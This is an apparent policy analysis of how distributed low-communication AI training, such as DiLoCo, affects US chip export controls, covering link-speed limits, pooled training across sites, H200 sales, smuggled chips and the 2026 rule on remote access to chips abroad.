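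According to summaries of the bills, the main duties fall on developers and their models, so developers would not avoid them just by moving chips to another site. The bills' effect on open runs would depend on whether the final definitions treat an organiser as the developer and count the compute that participants contribute.

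## What scattered training does to export controls

Export controls limit which chips developers can get, while compute thresholds govern how they may use them. The United States has tried to limit the speed of the links between chips, the number and power of the chips that China can buy, and the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in other countries. Scattered training has little effect on the link-speed limits, but it lets a country do more with the chips it has and could help a company get around the limits on renting.

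### Link speed

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered only chips that met both of two thresholds, one for arithmetic and one for communication. A chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it used, had to be at least 4,800. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

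Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the links between chips without slowing the arithmetic, as it did with the A800 and H800, two chips for the Chinese market. Developers could recover some of the lost speed with careful engineering. DeepSeek, for example, trained V3 on H800s and reserved part of each chip for managing data transfers.

BIS dropped the limit on link speed in October 2023 because chips just below the old limits could train large models almost as well as the restricted ones. It kept the measure of arithmetic, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area to stop buyers from combining more of the smaller chips instead. The revision also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, according to *More products and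 countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

| Chip | TPP | Links | Licence needed for China, 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 4.8 Tbps | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 5,000 | 3.2 Tbps | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 7.2 Tbps | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.2 Tbps | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,400 | 7.2 Tbps | No | Not at first |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 rule, so it has fast links and slow arithmetic, the reverse of the H800.

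Douillard and colleagues published DiLoCo a month after this change, so it played no part in it. DiLoCo also would not have made the old limit on link speed pointless. Chips in a large cluster exchange data both to average gradients and because they share a single copy of the model. DiLoCo makes the averaging rare, but chips that share a copy must still exchange data in every layer at every step. Training a trillion-parameter model takes 16,000 GB of memory, so one worker needs at least 200 H800s, which still depend on fast links. Link speed would stop mattering only if every chip could be a worker on its own, and an H800 has enough memory to train only about 5 billion parameters.

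No limit on chips could restrict the links between sites. In the simulations for Streaming DiLoCo, workers training a 100-billion-parameter model needed links of 1.1 to 5.2 Gbps. Even the H800's slowed-down links are at least 600 times faster. A speed limit low enough to stop sites from exchanging data would have to cover ordinary network equipment.

Kryś and colleagues accept that low-communication methods make some links less important, and they suggest that export controls could instead limit the networking inside a server and the speed of a chip's memory. These limits would at least apply to the connections that scattered training still needs. Judging by the H800, chip makers would design products just under any new limit and developers would adapt to them, so the rule would probably do more to raise the cost of training than to prevent it.

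One control in the 2022 rule did depend on computing power being concentrated in one place. It restricted sales for Chinese supercomputers, defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of high-precision computing power in 41,600 cubic feet or less, about the volume of a room 20 metres square and three metres high. Roughly 1,500 H100s would reach that limit. An owner could stay below it by putting the machines in separate buildings, and low-communication methods make this more practical. This matters little for AI chips, because they now need licences whatever building they go to.

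### Pooling a fixed number of chips

Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, divided equally among ten sites, and cannot buy more. If each site runs its chips at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, it can complete a training run of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP on its own.

If the ten sites train one model together, they lose some of their work because their copies of the model drift apart. The table assumes efficiencies of 80% and 40%. At 80%, the sites lose as much as the eight workers in Charles and colleagues' tests with 2.4 billion parameters. At 40%, they do about as badly as the 34 workers in Rahman's model. "Useful compute" is the compute a single site would need to train an equally good model.

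| Arrangement | Largest run (useful FLOP) | All training together (useful FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate runs | 2.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| One pooled run, 80% efficient | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| One pooled run, 40% efficient | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

Pooling makes the largest training run four to eight times bigger. Even at 40% efficiency, it brings the country to the 10^26 FLOP that Kaplan gave as the upper limit for most of 2026's Claude models. But pooling never increases the total amount of useful training the country can do, and at 40% efficiency the country loses more than half of what it could have done without pooling. If efficiency fell to 10%, pooling would no longer make the largest run any bigger.

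A developer could also reach the same size by running one site for longer. A single site would need 800 or 400 days to match the pooled runs, and the model would be out of date by then. Pooling therefore mostly saves the country time.

Companies also need the chips to serve users, test new ideas and generate attempts for reinforcement learning. If six of the ten sites are busy with this work, the other four can complete a run of 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 80% efficiency. At 40% efficiency, they can complete a run of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only 1.6 times what one site could do alone.

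An export control that halves the number of chips halves every figure in the table. Scattered chips used to be of little use for a large training run, and pooling weakens such a control only by removing that extra obstacle. A country whose companies can build big data centres never faced it, and US rules don't prevent a Chinese company from putting all its chips in one place.

### What China can buy

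For a time, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy. In January 2026, BIS began to review H200 licences case by case instead of refusing them by default. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) rate it about six times as powerful as an H20. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 39,000 H200s, or more than 230,000 H20s.

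Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese organisations buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories were expected to make that year. Actual purchases could be much lower, because Beijing has reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also takes Chinese chips, and it has told companies not to buy foreign ones unless they have to.

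The screening condition is poorly suited to scattered training because it concerns people who log in to someone else's chips. In a DiLoCo run, a buyer could train its own copy of a shared model on its own machines, without anyone else logging in, and send only outer gradients to a partner that is barred from buying chips. BIS might well treat this as violating other conditions, such as those on military use, but records of remote users would not reveal it.

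Other chips have reached China without licences. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts. That would be about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of the server and cooling. The estimate relies largely on private data. The public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of that gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them. Some of the servers are also ordinary ones, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI hardware.

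Pooling may help most with smuggled chips, since they probably arrive in smaller lots and go to more owners than legal ones do. A developer could combine them with H200s, Chinese-made chips and rented machines abroad, as long as each group of chips is large enough to hold the model.

### What Chinese developers have tested

Mixing chips from different makers in one tightly connected cluster is difficult because they use different software and the slowest chips slow down the rest. With DiLoCo, each cluster can keep its own software, as long as all the clusters use the same model and the same format for the outer gradients. Google's tests with two generations of its own chips showed that chips of unequal speed can train a model together, although Huawei and Nvidia clusters would differ far more than those two generations did.

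Published Chinese work covers parts of this. *H2*, a 2025 paper from Shanghai, describes training a 100-billion-parameter model on more than 1,000 chips from several vendors. The system assigned different layers to different kinds of chip and ran up to 16% faster than the paper's baseline, which used one kind. The test used real hardware, but it relied on fast direct connections between the chips and measured speed without producing a finished model. DiLoCoX used low-communication training on a model of similar size, with real A800 chips but artificially slowed links, and stopped after a short test.

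Reports of complete systems are harder to assess. In September 2024, Tom's Hardware reported a claim by the industry analyst Patrick Moorhead that a Chinese company had trained one model across several data centres and several types of chip. Moorhead had heard this in a private conversation, and the report did not name the company or the model. The claim is plausible, since American companies were also training models across sites at about that time, but it does not include the distance between the data centres, the method or the quality of the result.

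Chinese engineers have shown in separate tests that they can train on mixed chips and that they can use low-communication methods on large models. Neither test combined the two over real long-distance links or trained a competitive model that way. Such a run may have happened without being reported, because a company that depended on smuggled chips would have good reason to keep it secret.

### The rule on renting chips abroad

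Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could legally rent one. BIS had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In May 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences for advanced chips wherever they were based (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026), but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to such a subsidiary.

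The practice drew attention when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips overseas.

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to a company with its headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

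The rule also applies to chips that left the United States long ago. If a data centre bought them for other customers and later starts to provide significant computing power to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future purchases. Separately, sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for US companies, because buyers might pass the chips on.

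BIS exempted systems that recommend products or posts, such as those run by online shops and social media companies. These systems can use many AI chips, and demand for them varies over the day, so an owner could in principle lend idle chips to a training run at night. Methods like Decoupled DiLoCo make this practical. This change of use would need a licence above the limit, but an outsider would have trouble noticing it.

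The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may still build data centres there and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would extend export-control law to cloud services and could close this gap.

Early signs suggest the rule is having an effect. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by the firm's count, customers or providers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business since the rule came out. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks have paused loans for related projects.

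### Dividing a run among providers

The rule defines significant computing power as more than 12 million TPP. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each, or some 340 of the newer B200s. In 100 days, 760 H100s could complete a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Because TPP measures capacity and not total use, a customer who kept the chips for a year could do almost four times as much computation without exceeding the limit.

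A customer could try to get more by renting just under the limit from many providers and linking the rentals with DiLoCo. Memory would not be an obstacle, since 760 H100s have enough to train a model with more than 3 trillion parameters. The table shows how many data centres the customer would need for a 100-day run. The last column adjusts for the number of workers, using Epoch AI's naive rule that every eightfold increase in workers raises the compute needed by 50%.

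| Size of run | H100s needed in one place | Data centres, no penalty | Data centres, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,900 | 6 | 8 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 39,000 | 51 | 130 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 193,000 | 255 | 970 |

Renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would mean signing 130 contracts without any provider or BIS noticing a pattern. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take only eight contracts, and would still use 20 times as much compute as training Covenant-72B did.

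Whether dividing the work would be legal depends on how BIS interprets its rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers" combined. Sites can be linked digitally, and they count as linked if they pool their machines, spread jobs among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they work as one system. One company's sites would normally count together if it runs them as a single system. The law firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

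Data centres with different owners are harder to classify. In a DiLoCo run, they would share a workload over digital links and each hold a copy of the same model, which seems to match the definition. But the owners might have no connection with each other, and only the customer's software would join the machines, for a few minutes at a time. Morrison Foerster lists the method of adding up sites among the main points on which companies should consider sending comments to BIS, which is accepting them until 19 January 2027.

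Even if BIS counts the sites together, it has to show that a supplier knew. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers and those customers' owners. A provider that rents 700 H100s to a company with a hidden Chinese parent might still have no reason to suspect that seven other providers have done the same.

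Heim and Egan foresaw this problem in their 2023 submission to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. They recommended that cloud companies report customers who come close to the limit and compare their lists. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they share without showing each other the rest. Comparing lists would catch a customer who uses the same name everywhere, but not one who sets up a different company for each rental.

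The other remedy is to lower the limits. Members of a working group that advised Tang and Tran pointed out that if a developer can split a job among about ten clusters, the limit has to be about a tenth of what the run needs. The BIS limit of 760 H100s is even lower than that for the largest runs, at about a fiftieth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP needs. To stop a run of 10^25 FLOP with the same margin, the limit would have to be under 80 H100s. Many universities and start-ups rent that many, and Tang and Tran warn that finding coordinated accounts among them would require cloud companies to collect much more information about lawful customers.

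A Chinese company could avoid splitting its training by renting foreign chips to serve its users, which would free its own chips for training. Serving is easy to divide because each copy of a finished model works independently. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that companies could move small jobs to foreign clouds for this purpose, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis now expects Chinese labs to train at home and serve users from overseas. Ten rentals just under the limit would free 7,600 chips, or three-quarters of a site in the ten-site example. The rule covers serving as well as training, but the company would not have to link the rentals, so it would be harder to argue that they count as one.

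### Whether scarcity speeds up the research

Export controls may also encourage the research that makes scattered training possible, because the harder it is to buy chips, the more a developer gains from methods that use every available one. A developer with 100,000 chips spread across ten places could use DiLoCo to make its largest run several times bigger, but would gain little from it if all the chips were in one building.

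Much of the research is public. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo and its main successors, Prime Intellect released its code, and US export controls do not apply to published research. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also abolished an export classification for AI model parameters, from a Biden-era rule that BIS never enforced. Controls on chips therefore do little to stop the methods from spreading.

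This argument shows that restricted developers have a motive, but not that restrictions have caused much of the progress. Google, which has had no trouble getting chips, developed methods to cope with failures, use spare machines and train across distant sites. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research wanted to train models without owning a large data centre. Most of this work would probably have happened without export controls. Restrictions may have a stronger effect on Chinese chip-making, since Tang and Tran warn that every added condition on American hardware gives Beijing another reason to rely on its own chips.

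Kryś and colleagues argue that export controls will remain relevant, because low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce how much they need. Large American companies can also adopt any method that proves useful. The best chips remain expensive for everyone else, partly because very fast memory often makes up nearly half of a chip's cost.

Scattered training helps the restricted country most while its rivals have no need to use it, as the ten-site example shows. The largest data centres of late 2025 held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, 30 times as many as one of the country's sites. Pooling all ten sites at 80% efficiency gives the country the equivalent of 80,000 chips in one place, which cuts the gap to less than fourfold. But if the owner of five of those large data centres pools them in the same way, it gets the equivalent of 1.2 million chips,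 and the gap widens again to 15-fold.

The benefit is also limited, because once all ten sites are working together at full efficiency, better synchronization methods cannot make the run any larger. Further growth takes more chips or other algorithmic improvements. Decisions about chip sales can easily matter more. The January policy might allow sales of just under a million H200s, which would be ten times the country's entire stock.
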